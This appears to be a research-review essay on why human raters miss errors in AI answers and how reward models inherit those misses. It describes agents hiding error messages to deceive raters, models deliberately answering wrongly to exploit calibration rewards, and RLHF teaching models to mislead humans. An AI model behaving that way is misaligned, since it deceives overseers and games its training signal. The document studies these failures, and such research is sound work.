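Sah and colleagues studied students and fictional advisers, so applying this explanation to raters of model answers also relies partly on analogy. The ChatGPT users studied by Ding and colleagues seldom checked where a citation led, which fits the explanation, but they may just have been uninterested. Every search lowers the hourly wage of a crowd worker paid per pair of answers, who earns nothing extra for catching an error unless somebody audits the ratings.

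## Whether expertise, time or tools help raters find errors

A developer who wants raters to catch more errors can hire more knowledgeable raters, give raters more time and a reason to use it, or supply a tool that does part of the checking. The phrase "expert rater" blurs these remedies because it can refer to a person's credentials, their ability to check a particular claim, or the conditions they work under. An astronomer would immediately notice the error if an answer named Mercury as the hottest planet. A lawyer might not, but could check in half a minute. An astronomer who skims forty answers an hour for a flat fee might also miss the error.

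### Careful readers and subject specialists

Credentials seem to help raters find errors even in unrelated subjects. The experts in Wu and Aji's comparison had postgraduate degrees but no special knowledge of the questions, yet they noticed factual errors much more reliably than the crowd did. But when they rated helpfulness, they favoured longer answers more strongly than the crowd did.

*LongEval* (2023), a set of guidelines for judging long summaries, reports a similar gap. Researchers altered some summaries, then asked would-be raters whether a summary contained an error. Workers from the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk got 62% right, though all of them held the site's "Master's" badge and had approval ratings above 90%. Freelancers with professional writing experience got 90% right. They also agreed with one another far more, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.71 against 0.15 for the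 Mechanical Turk workers. The task required no subject knowledge, so the freelancers probably did better because they read more closely.

Subject knowledge affects what raters look for. In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired specialists in seven fields, including biology, law and history, who each had at least a bachelor's degree and work experience in their field. The specialists compared pairs of answers, some written by Reddit users and some by GPT-3, and wrote a paragraph justifying each choice. The researchers analysed 50 of these justifications alongside 50 that crowd raters had written for WebGPT, an earlier OpenAI project.

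The specialists mentioned factual accuracy in 36 justifications and the crowd raters in 20. The specialists also treated completeness as decisive 12 times, compared with 6 for the crowd raters. One specialist rejected an answer about blood clots because it wrongly implied that blood thinners break up clots. The crowd raters more often based their choices on conciseness or specific detail, which anyone can judge. But both groups most often chose answers for their ease of understanding.

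The comparison probably overstates the difference. The two groups judged different questions and different models, and the specialists had to explain their judgments while the crowd raters could choose not to. The specialists' justifications were also about three times as long, so they had more room to mention any factor, including accuracy. Mentioning accuracy also doesn't prove that a rater found a real error.

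Specialists in the same field often disagreed about which answer was better, with kappa (agreement beyond chance) ranging from 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history. Xu and colleagues attribute this to specialists weighing the same strengths and faults differently, not to carelessness. Hiring specialists may therefore reduce the number of missed errors without settling how much an error should count against an answer.

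In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten experts tested a system that answers scholarly questions. One noticed that the system had not recognised two states as mutually exclusive, an error that only someone with knowledge of the field would see. Yet when the system gave full citations, only one of the ten set out to check them. The others found wrong citations by accident, if at all. Most of the experts also preferred being told that the system lacked information to getting an unreliable answer, unlike the users in earlier experiments who chose a confident falsehood over "I don't know". People who would have to use an answer in their own research may have more reason to value a warning.

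In *An Expert-grounded benchmark of General Purpose LLMs in LCA* (2025), specialists judged answers about life cycle assessment, the study of a product's environmental effects from raw materials to disposal. They found incorrect or misleading information in 37.2% of answers. The share ranged from 25% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and two versions of Llama 4 to 62.5% for DeepSeek-R1. But reviewers said during a trial phase that they might put an accurate answer in this category because of its explanation or formatting. Some of the 37.2% may therefore be accurate answers that might have passed if they had been written more fluently.

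### Programmers who could run the code

Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, studied raters who had relevant skills and good means of checking answers. The researchers took 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, and compared ChatGPT's answers with the accepted human ones and with documentation. They found incorrect information in 52% of ChatGPT's answers. The free version of ChatGPT then ran on GPT-3.5, so this figure is weak evidence about current models.

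Twelve programmers then compared ChatGPT's answers with human answers to some of eight questions, five of which ChatGPT had answered incorrectly. Eleven were students, one worked in industry, and all had at least three years of experience. They could search the web, read manuals and run the code, but they could not look up the question on Stack Overflow or enter it into ChatGPT. All twelve tested part of at least one answer, but they still overlooked incorrect information 39% of the time.

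The programmers preferred the human answer in 65% of comparisons and ChatGPT's in 35%. Of the ChatGPT answers they preferred, 77% were wrong. ChatGPT was wrong on five of the eight questions, so if the programmers had chosen at random, about 62% of the ChatGPT answers they picked would have been wrong. They preferred ChatGPT's answer only about 20 times, so the difference between 77% and 62% could easily be chance and is weak evidence that they favored wrong answers. Still, raters who noticed the errors should have preferred ChatGPT mainly on the three questions it answered correctly, and there is no sign that they did.

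The programmers probably missed most of these errors rather than discounted them, because ten of the twelve named correctness as a main influence on their preferences. When asked why they had accepted wrong answers, seven cited ChatGPT's logical explanations and its thorough, readable solutions, and six cited their own lack of expertise. However, Kabir and colleagues found no significant link between overlooking errors and familiarity with the topic. The study covered only 56 pairs of answers and relied on self-reported familiarity, so it could have detected only a strong link.

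Lack of time is at least as plausible an explanation. Each programmer had 20 minutes and got through about five questions, or roughly four minutes for each pair of answers. They tended to miss errors that could be found only by running code or reading long documentation. They could have checked most of the claims but didn't have time to check them all.

The set-up also helped participants in ways that ordinary rating does not. They could tell which answer was ChatGPT's about 81% of the time, which may have made them more wary. Four said they looked for errors by comparing the two answers. That works well when one answer is a human programmer's accepted solution, but when both come from chatbots, they may contain the same mistake.

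### Patients and doctors

Medical studies let us compare people who cannot check a claim with people trained to do so. For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues collected patients' questions and doctors' replies from HealthTap, an online health platform, and had GPT-3 answer the same questions. Four physicians judged the accuracy of GPT-3's answers. In one experiment, 96 members of the public then read a mix of replies without knowing who had written them.

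| Reply | Readers who judged it valid | Trust (1–5) | Ease of understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.58 |
| GPT-3, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 4.48 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.97 |

Readers accepted the low-accuracy answers nearly as often as the accurate ones. The difference between low-accuracy answers and doctors' replies was not statistically significant, so the study does not show that people trust bad AI advice more than a doctor. Readers found both kinds of AI answer easier to understand than the doctors' replies. The researchers measured length, sentiment and a standard readability score, found no significant differences, and concluded that language could not explain the ratings. But these measures miss much of what makes text fluent. For example, one doctor's reply about taping the fingers to prevent injury had unclosed brackets and several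 misspellings, while GPT-3's reply was in tidy sentences.

The 87% is not a false positive rate, because an answer counted as "low accuracy" if most of the physicians marked it "maybe" or worse. Such an answer could contain doubtful or incomplete advice but no outright error.

The physicians' judgements may also have depended on knowing the source of each reply. Three of the original four, who knew which replies came from the AI, rated its answers significantly less accurate than the doctors'. Six other physicians rated the same replies without labels and found no significant difference. The two groups were different people, so the labels may not explain the whole change. But if they explain much of it, the original physicians had put some reasonable answers in the low-accuracy group, and the public was less mistaken in approving of them than it seems.

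Doctors also miss errors when the task resembles their daily work. In a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-written drafts of replies to patients, four of which contained errors. The physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. A summary by epocrates, a clinical reference service, reports that 13 to 15 of the participants failed to deal adequately with each error, although physicians sent only 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Several must therefore have edited a draft without adequately correcting the error. Three quarters of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

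Doctors in another trial had considerably more time. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes 44 physicians in Pakistan who diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. About 70% consulted the optional recommendations from GPT-4o, according to NEJM Clinician. One group received sound recommendations, while the other received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

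Diagnostic accuracy averaged 84.9% with sound AI advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the difference on the other three was about 28 points. The trial had no group that worked without AI, so some of this difference may reflect the lack of good advice rather than harm from bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, however, reports an experiment in which wrong AI recommendations lowered the accuracy of 223 healthcare professionals below the level they reached without AI recommendations.

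Experience gives some protection against wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, another 2026 review, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
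|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The least and most experienced groups differed by under 3 points when the suggestion was right and by about 26 when it was wrong. A developer who tested raters mostly on correct answers could therefore conclude that expertise makes no difference. Even the most experienced radiologists graded fewer than half of the images correctly when the suggestion was misleading. Because they were judging images rather than prose, and the suggestions contained no persuasive wording, their mistakes show that people can defer to an AI system without being swayed by its style.

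### Evidence or a verdict from an AI assistant

If people miss errors because checking takes too long, a program could do some of the searching. But the medical results suggest that raters may adopt the program's mistakes. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences from answers by the company's Gemini models. Carefully chosen human raters had already labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and these labels served as the answer key.

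The researchers built an AI fact-checker that split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of runs that agreed with it as the fact-checker's confidence. On the full set it was right 87.7% of the time, while crowd raters from Prolific, working alone, were right 75.1% of the time. These figures count true sentences accepted as well as false ones caught, so they don't show what share of the false sentences was caught.

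Combining about five ratings by majority vote raised the crowd's accuracy to 80.6%. If five raters were each right 75% of the time and made their mistakes independently, the majority would be right about 90% of the time. The much smaller gain implies that raters tended to be wrong about the same sentences, and adding more raters does little to catch errors that nearly everyone misses.

The fact-checker was right on only 60.5% of the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, while the human majority was right on 71.3%. Jain and colleagues therefore used the human majority for those 280 sentences and the fact-checker's verdict for the rest. This combination was right 89.3% of the time, better than either alone.

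The next experiment examined what kind of help people should get on those difficult sentences. The researchers divided raters into ten groups, one without help and nine that saw different parts of the fact-checker's output. Showing search results with selected quotations raised average individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. No other form of help produced a statistically significant overall gain. The reason becomes clear when the cases where the fact-checker was right are separated from those where it was wrong.

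| What raters saw | Raters' accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Raters' accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% (no significant change) |
| Verdict only | Higher | No significant change |
| Verdict and confidence | Higher | Significantly lower |
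| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly lower |
| The same with confidence | 84% | Significantly lower |
| Two opposing cases | No significant change | No significant change |

Raters relied on the fact-checking assistant when it was wrong, but mainly when they saw its verdict with reasoning or a confidence score. The fullest output helped most in the easier cases, where the assistant was right, and did the most harm where it was wrong. Quotations alone helped when the assistant was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Raters still had to decide whether the quotations supported the sentence, and some quotations may have been useful even when the assistant drew the wrong conclusion from them. *To Believe or Not To Believe*, an earlier study of people checking extracted information, found the same contrast between source text and a model's explanations.

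The researchers also gave some raters two arguments, one that the sentence was accurate and one that it was not. This form of debate avoided overreliance, but the raters were only about as accurate as people without help, perhaps because they ignored both arguments. Debate also did significantly worse than quotations.

Jain and colleagues then collected more ratings from people who were shown quotations, and combined these with the fact-checker's confident verdicts. Accuracy on the full set reached 91.3%, compared with 89.3% for the earlier combination with unaided raters. Since people decided only 280 of the 1,918 sentences, even much better judgement could raise the total by only a few points. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the quotations from that of practice, because the aided ratings came later and many of the raters had done the task before.

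Practice raised the accuracy of unaided individuals from 75.1% to 82.7% in a third round with the same pool of people. Quotations no longer helped on the hard sentences, and the full output with verdict and confidence significantly reduced accuracy. The fact-checker combined with these practised raters scored 90.3%, so practice could account for much of the gain that the researchers had credited to quotations.

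The researchers didn't randomly assign people to gain experience, so the improvement may have other causes. Weaker raters may have dropped out, and some of those who stayed may have remembered sentences from earlier rounds. Raters also seem to have slowed down, from about 2.4 minutes a sentence in the first round to 4.6 in the third, based on the reported rates averaged over aided and unaided groups. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the extra time rather than from greater skill.

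### Critiques written by a model

Another kind of assistant points out faults instead of gathering evidence. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a version of GPT-4 called CriticGPT to write comments on ChatGPT's code. To get code with known errors, OpenAI paid programmers to insert subtle bugs and describe them. The programmers had to confirm that an existing critic model missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, so that the test would not favour machines. CriticGPT was trained through RLHF on other ratings from the same programmers.

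The human reviewers were probably better placed to find errors than most raters. They came from the group whose ratings trained ChatGPT, had a median of five years' experience with Python, and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. They could run the code, consult manuals and decline a task. But CriticGPT and an ordinary version of ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than they did. On a hard subset, where a separate bug classifier had been most confidently wrong, the AI critics still caught about 54% of the bugs.

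McAleese and colleagues attribute the human shortfall mainly to short reviews, then to gaps in knowledge of particular code libraries, and last to the difficulty of the bugs. They judged this order after reading the reviews and did not test each cause separately. If it is right, many misses happened because reviewers stopped looking, even though they had 50 minutes.

The critics also complained about trivial matters and reported nonexistent bugs far more often than people did. In one example, CriticGPT correctly warned that a function meant to keep users inside a safe folder could be tricked with a similarly named folder, but it also exaggerated several smaller issues. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include an imaginary one. A developer can ask for longer or shorter critiques, but McAleese and colleagues did not know which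 balance would produce the best training data.

People who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more comprehensive reviews than people working alone. They mainly filtered the comments, deleting them more often than they added their own. Their reviews were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's but contained fewer false alarms. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that people with help outperform those without it 60% of the time. This means that other raters preferred the assisted review in about 60% of comparisons, not that assisted reviewers caught 60% of the bugs.

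Critiques also helped people find problems in real training data. McAleese and colleagues ran a critic on ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which weren't about code. When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of these cases judged that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without critiques, only 6% received similarly poor ratings.

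The two percentages are shares of different groups. The 24% applies only to the "flawless" answers that the critic flagged. If it flagged half of all "flawless" answers, for instance, the confirmed problems would amount to 12% of the total. Reading the critique may also have made some raters judge more harshly. But both figures suggest that a single rater's approval is weak evidence that an answer has no serious fault.

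Critiques made no significant difference in a harder task. Programmers saw two solutions to a contest problem and had 20 minutes to pick the one that passed all the problem's tests, without running any code. The researchers had needed many attempts to get a correct solution from ChatGPT, and a single critique by a similar model was apparently not enough to show which solution was correct. A critic helps only with errors it can find, and this one was an early GPT-4 model, far less capable than those of 2026.

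### Changing the rating task

Developers can also change the task without hiring specialists or adding an assistant, for example by having raters mark separate claims or sentences instead of scoring the whole answer. Jain and colleagues chose single sentences partly because reliable labels for them were easier to collect. McAleese and colleagues found that reviewers agreed much more often on whether a critique mentioned a specified bug than on which critique was better overall, a question that leaves more room for taste. The study with life cycle assessment specialists also recommended reviewing answers in steps, because a single yes-or-no verdict had mixed errors with poor explanations.

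But raters can agree and still be wrong, and narrower questions don't give them knowledge they lack. Wu and Aji's crowd raters gave nearly the same accuracy scores to true and badly wrong answers even when they rated accuracy separately. In Hosking and colleagues' study, error checklists strengthened the link between errors and overall scores, but the raters may still have marked the wrong errors. None of these studies had the same people judge the same answers both claim by claim and as a whole, which would show how many more errors they catch when they check each claim.

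Marking every sentence has its own costs. At 2.4 minutes a sentence, one person would need 48 minutes for an answer of 20 sentences, and five people would need four hours between them. False alarms accumulate as well. If a rater wrongly flags 5% of true sentences, independently of one another, the chance that a fully correct answer of 20 sentences receives at least one false flag is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

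so a developer should not reject an answer because of a single mark. Sentence marks also miss omissions, which mattered to Xu and colleagues' specialists. An answer about chest pain could consist entirely of true sentences and never mention that the patient should call an ambulance.

Access to sources helps raters most when the relevant passage is already on the screen. Jain and colleagues' raters did better with selected quotations than with no help, but a list of search results alone made no difference. The scholars who received full citations mostly did not check them. However, a selected passage can only help with the claims it covers, so the choice of passages limits which errors raters can find. Xu and colleagues note that WebGPT's crowd raters judged accuracy by checking whether the supplied documents supported a statement, which left parts of an answer unexamined.

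The evidence on time is suggestive but indirect. Kabir and colleagues' programmers missed errors with about four minutes for a pair of answers, and experiments with reading questions from QuALITY and programming problems from APPS also put evaluators under time pressure. Yet OpenAI's reviewers missed many bugs in 50 minutes. Comparing these studies can't isolate the effect of time, because they also differ in the difficulty of the errors, the skill of the raters and the tools available. A direct test would randomly give raters five, fifteen or fifty minutes for the same answers, give them a reason to use the extra time, and count the known errors they find.

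Higher pay does not automatically give raters an incentive to find errors. Hosking and colleagues paid raters twice as much to mark errors as to give overall scores, but the extra pay was for a longer task and did not depend on the result. Xu and colleagues paid a flat $3.25 a question, so a specialist who took 30 minutes earned $6.50 an hour and one who took 15 minutes earned $13. Jain and colleagues varied neither pay nor time, so their results cannot show how much either would improve accuracy.

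A bonus for confirmed errors could make checking worthwhile for raters. Suppose again that a search costs a rater 15p of time and that 18% of confident-sounding claims are false. Checking such a claim pays only if catching an error is worth more than 15p ÷ 0.18, or about 83p. If the developer audits one rating in ten, the bonus for each confirmed error has to be about £8.30 to be worth 83p on average. Raters could then make money by flagging everything without checking, so the developer would also have to deduct at least about £1.80 for each false alarm found in an audit. The auditor also has to be able to recognise the errors, and on a difficult subject may be as easy to mislead as the rater.

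## How raters' mistakes enter reward models

A reward model learns to predict which answer raters prefer, whether or not that answer is true. An error therefore lowers an answer's score only if enough raters notice it to change which answer is preferred.

Suppose a wrong, assertive answer ("It's certainly Mercury") competes with a correct, hedged one ("I think it's Venus"). Every rater who notices the error chooses Venus, and 70% of the others choose Mercury because it sounds surer. If *d* is the share of raters who notice the error, the wrong answer wins this share of the choices:

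0.7 × (1 − *d*)

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the difference between the two scores is the natural logarithm of wins divided by losses.

| Raters who notice the error | Choices won by the wrong answer | Its learned score advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 0.85 |
| 20% | 56% | 0.24 |
| 29% | 50% | 0 |
| 40% | 42% | −0.32 |
| 60% | 28% | −0.94 |

Raters choose the two answers equally often when about 29% of them (1 − 0.5/0.7) notice the error. If fewer notice, the reward model learns to score the false answer higher, even though nobody who noticed the error chose it. If 10% of those who notice choose the false answer anyway, this threshold rises to 33%.

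Collecting more votes does not help when detection is below the threshold. If a developer asks five independent raters and keeps only the majority's choice, the wrong answer's share at 20% detection rises from 56% to 61%, and its score advantage nearly doubles to 0.45. At 40% detection, the same procedure raises the correct answer's share from 58% to 65%.

Training can turn a small advantage into a large change in behaviour. In theory, RLHF multiplies the odds that a model writes one answer instead of another by

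e^(score difference / β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With β at 0.1, an advantage of 0.24 multiplies the odds by about 11. A model that began by writing the two answers equally often would end up writing the wrong one about 92% of the time. Real training usually stops short of this limit, but it shows how a 56% majority among raters can become a near-uniform habit in a model.

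### Raters who see only part of what happened

The raters in this example could look up the planet. But people who rate AI agents often can't see the work at all, because the agent runs commands or reads web pages in the background and shows them only part of the result. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out mathematically what RLHF does in this situation.

Their imaginary rater sees part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and values the result according to that belief. RLHF then maximises the value the rater believes in, which may differ from the true value. The rater *overestimates* a result when its believed value is higher than its true value, and *underestimates* it when the believed value is lower. Lang and colleagues average these errors over everything a model does, then compare the model that RLHF favours with the truly best one. They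 define two failures:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the rater overestimates the model's work more than the best model's work, and the model looks better as a result.
- **Overjustification:** the rater underestimates the model's work less, but the work is truly worse, because the model has paid a cost to make a good impression.

With invented values, each failure can occur in a chatbot's answers. The model can answer question 2 but lacks the information to answer question 1.

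| Question | Answer | True value | Value the rater believes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Admits it does not know | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 1 | Invents an assertive answer | 0 | 0.8 |
| 2 | Correct and brief | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 2 | Correct, with more supporting detail than the user wants | 0.9 | 0.9 |

RLHF favours the invented answer to question 1, which is called deceptive inflation, and the overlong answer to question 2, which is called overjustification. "Deceptive" here means that the answer produces a false belief, and does not imply any intention to deceive.

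Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these failures must occur under two conditions. First, what happened must fully determine what the rater sees. Second, the model that looks best to the rater must have a higher believed value (the value the rater thinks it has) but a lower true value than the truly best model. The gap between believed and true value is then larger for the model that looks best. Since that gap equals overestimation minus underestimation, this model must have more overestimation or less underestimation than the truly best one.

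Their main example is an agent that installs software and can hide its error messages. When the log contains no message about a program, the rater does not know whether the agent skipped the installation or tried, failed and hid the error. If the rater is not suspicious enough, hiding errors earns the higher score. In a simulation, the agent's behaviour changed at exactly the level of suspicion the theory predicted. This threshold resembles the break-even detection rate, since in both cases enough doubt among raters stops the misleading option from scoring higher.

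In another example, a successful installation produces no message unless the agent turns on detailed logging. A rater who is too quick to suspect failure when there is no message pushes the agent to produce long logs that the rater would prefer not to read. Making raters more sceptical can therefore replace deceptive inflation with overjustification.

The theorem does not predict how often these failures occur or how much harm they do. It also assumes one rater with fixed preferences and unlimited comparisons. Extending it to raters who could check an answer but don't is reasonable, because the score still depends on what the rater believed. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on the pairs without a separate reward model, has the same problem.

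Lang and colleagues also tried giving the learning algorithm a correct account of the rater's beliefs. In three of four simulated cases it found the best behaviour, which ordinary RLHF had missed, although they attribute one of the three to luck. The method requires an account of what raters believe about everything they can't see, which no developer has. Even that may not be enough, because if a successful installation looks the same whether error messages are hidden or shown, the rater's choices can't reveal how much they mind the hiding, however many are collected.

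### Reward models that favour high confidence

Reward models can also favour confidence in a form that raters seldom see. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, added confidence scores from 0 to 10 to the answers in RewardBench, a collection of questions that each have a "chosen" and a "rejected" answer. An instruction explained the scale. The scores were random numbers within a high range (7–10) or a low one (0–3), so they carried no information about the answers. The researchers compared four conditions:

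| Condition | Answers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Chosen and rejected, without scores | The chosen answer usually won |
| Reversed confidence | Chosen with 0–3, rejected with 7–10 | The rejected answer won far more often than before |
| Same chosen answer | One copy with 7–10, one with 0–3 | The high-confidence copy consistently won |
| Same rejected answer | One copy with 7–10, one with 0–3 | The high-confidence copy consistently won |

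These results come from one conventional reward model and one model trained by direct preference optimisation. The other reward models that Leng and colleagues tested had the same bias to varying degrees. The bias was weaker when they removed the instruction about the scale.

The researchers then measured expected calibration error before and after RLHF. This metric groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. They report that ordinary RLHF made calibration worse, but their figures are mixed. For Llama 3 8B, the error fell in 9 of 12 comparisons. When Mistral 7B answered directly, the error rose on 5 of 6 tests, but by less than 2 percentage points each time.

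The Llama results still support the idea that RLHF made the model sound more confident. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level it states, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. The table shows Llama's average confidence, calculated this way, on three tests where it reasoned step by step: school maths problems (GSM8K), common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA) and questions about popular misconceptions (TruthfulQA).

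| Test | Accuracy before → after | Calibration error before → after | Implied confidence before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 54.8% → 73.9% | 43.7 → 25.7 points | 98.5% → 99.6% |
| CommonsenseQA | 71.0% → 73.6% | 19.3 → 17.7 points | 90.3% → 91.3% |
| TruthfulQA | 41.7% → 41.1% | 44.4 → 47.3 points | 86.1% → 88.4% |

On this calculation, confidence rose in all 12 Llama comparisons, by 0.2 to 2.3 points. Calibration error often fell anyway because the model got more questions right. The increase in confidence was small partly because the model's stated confidence was already very high before RLHF.

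No human rater judged these confidence scores, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about people. Ordinary preference data rarely contain such scores, so the reward models are unlikely to have copied a human preference for a 9 over a 2. They may have generalised from raters' choices between assertive and hesitant prose. They may also have treated the number as a rating of the answer's quality, since the instruction was to give confidence in the answer's "accuracy or helpfulness".

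A reward model could learn to penalise hedging even from the choices of raters who never make a mistake. In *Wrong with Confidence*, models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. At those rates, if raters compared one right answer with one wrong answer and always chose the right one, hedged answers would still lose more than two thirds of the time. A reward model that cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones would learn to penalise hedging, even in a correct answer.

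Newer reward models have a similar bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including the top-ranked model on RewardBench 2, by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. All five preferred wrong answers without the hedge to the same answers with it. When the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. This test resembles the Mercury and Venus comparison, but with reward models choosing the answer.

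### Styles that people reject and reward models like

To find out how much of a reward model's preferences come from people, researchers need to compare its scores with human judgments of the same pairs of answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this for five features: length, list-like structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to strengthen one feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. Both versions had therefore been rewritten, and they differed mainly in that feature. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the majority vote was used as the human preference. Crowd workers judged the pairs for four features, but the researchers judged those for vagueness because the questions needed specialist knowledge.

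On average, the features had a correlation of −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with those of a strong reward model. People chose the longer version 33.7% of the time, while the four reward models in the study chose it 60.1% of the time. The reward models chose the version with more jargon slightly less than half the time (47.5%), but still much more often than people did (20.9%).

By contrast, the reward models chose the structured version 89.5% of the time, about as often as people did. They chose sycophantic answers slightly less often than people did.

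The human judgements of length were noisy. The reported agreement rate implies that all three people agreed on only about one pair in six. But random choices would push the human figure towards 50%, so noise is unlikely to explain why people rejected the longer version so often.

Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data and found weaker patterns. When only one answer in a pair was structured, it was the chosen one 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

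A reward model can exaggerate such a pattern even if nothing goes wrong in its training. Suppose it learns perfectly that raters choose a certain style 55% of the time. It will score that style 0.2 higher. If two answers differ only in style, the favoured one will always score higher, so counting only which answer scored higher turns a 55% preference into a 100% one. Training a chatbot to maximise the score has a similar effect, because using the favoured style raises the score of every answer, even if only slightly.

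People rejected jargon in the rewritten pairs, although it was slightly more common in the chosen answers of the training data. A likely reason is that jargon often accompanies something raters value. A technical answer may be more precise, or come from a more capable model. The reward model can detect terminology more easily than precision, so it partly rewards the terminology instead. Rewriting an answer in jargon adds the terminology without the precision, and people dislike the result. As another explanation, Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that people notice a feature more when it is the main difference between two answers.

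A chatbot may therefore pad its answers even if raters did not want padding. The raters may have chosen longer answers because they contained more information, and the reward model may have learned to reward length itself. Raters are more responsible for numbered lists, which they chose as often as the reward models did. The study did not test assertive wording or false claims, so it does not show how much of the bias towards confidence comes from people.

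### Correcting the reward

Leng and colleagues propose two corrections for the confidence bias. One retrains the reward model on copies of chosen and rejected answers with random confidence scores. It learns to prefer high confidence on chosen answers and low confidence on rejected ones. The other leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores during RLHF. It removes the stated confidence, scores the bare answer, and compares the result with a running average of recent scores. It then adds

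2 × (score − average) × (confidence − 0.5)

with confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer that scores 1 point above the average with a confidence of 0.9 gains 0.8, while one that scores 1 point below it with the same confidence loses 0.8.

When Llama answered CommonsenseQA questions directly, its calibration error was 17.3 points after ordinary RLHF, 12.1 with the retrained reward model and 4.6 with adjusted scores. Accuracy stayed at about 77%. But both methods treat a chosen or high-scoring answer as one that deserves confidence, without checking whether it is true. If 56% of raters chose Mercury, the corrections would usually teach the model to be confident about Mercury.

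Rewards based on checked answers avoid this problem. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied schemes that depend on whether an answer is right and on *c*, the model's stated confidence. A simple scheme gives −(1 − *c*)² for a right answer and −*c*² for a wrong one. It rewards calibration, but a model can earn the maximum of 0 by answering wrongly on purpose and stating zero confidence. Tan and colleagues found models exploiting flawed schemes this way on practical datasets.

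Adding 1 point for a right answer removes the incentive to answer wrongly on purpose. A model with a 60% chance of being right then earns an average of 0.36 points if it states a confidence of 0.6, 0.20 if it claims certainty, and 0 if it deliberately answers wrongly with zero confidence. But the scheme requires questions with known correct answers, so it can't replace raters on questions without them.

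Developers can also target stylistic biases directly. Bharadwaj and colleagues added an unwanted feature to rejected answers and trained reward models on the new pairs. Training on the combined pairs for length, jargon and vagueness reduced the preference for longer answers from 60.1% to 45.2% and the preference for jargon from 47.5% to about 23%, much closer to the human figures. Fein and colleagues instead removed the pattern in reward models' internal activity that separates hedged answers from direct ones. The models then tended to prefer direct answers when they had ranked the right answer first, and hedged answers when they had not.

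Removing one bias can strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model using RLHF with a penalty for long answers. Its answers became shorter, but it also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended trivia questions right. RLHF without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the overconfidence in this experiment.

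The usual tests could not have revealed this, because they apply the corrected reward model to a fixed set of answers. A trained chatbot writes different answers, which may benefit from biases that had little effect on the test set. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on such corrections and found that none reported enough evidence to show that its correction removed a bias without shifting it elsewhere or overcorrecting. They recommend optimising answers against the corrected reward, starting from at least two different models, and then measuring the length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness of the resulting answers.

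## Whether training on human approval makes wrong answers more convincing

A chatbot may earn a high reward from a biased reward model by padding every answer, but readers notice the padding and dislike it. Training does more harm if it produces wrong answers that people accept. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested for this with human raters and found a large effect. The paper appeared in 2025 at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. A critique posted in December 2025 disputes what caused the effect.

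### Correctness, ratings and the training reward

Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards:

- **Correctness:** whether the answer is right, according to careful experts with no time limit.
- **Human rating:** whether a person with limited time thinks the answer is right.
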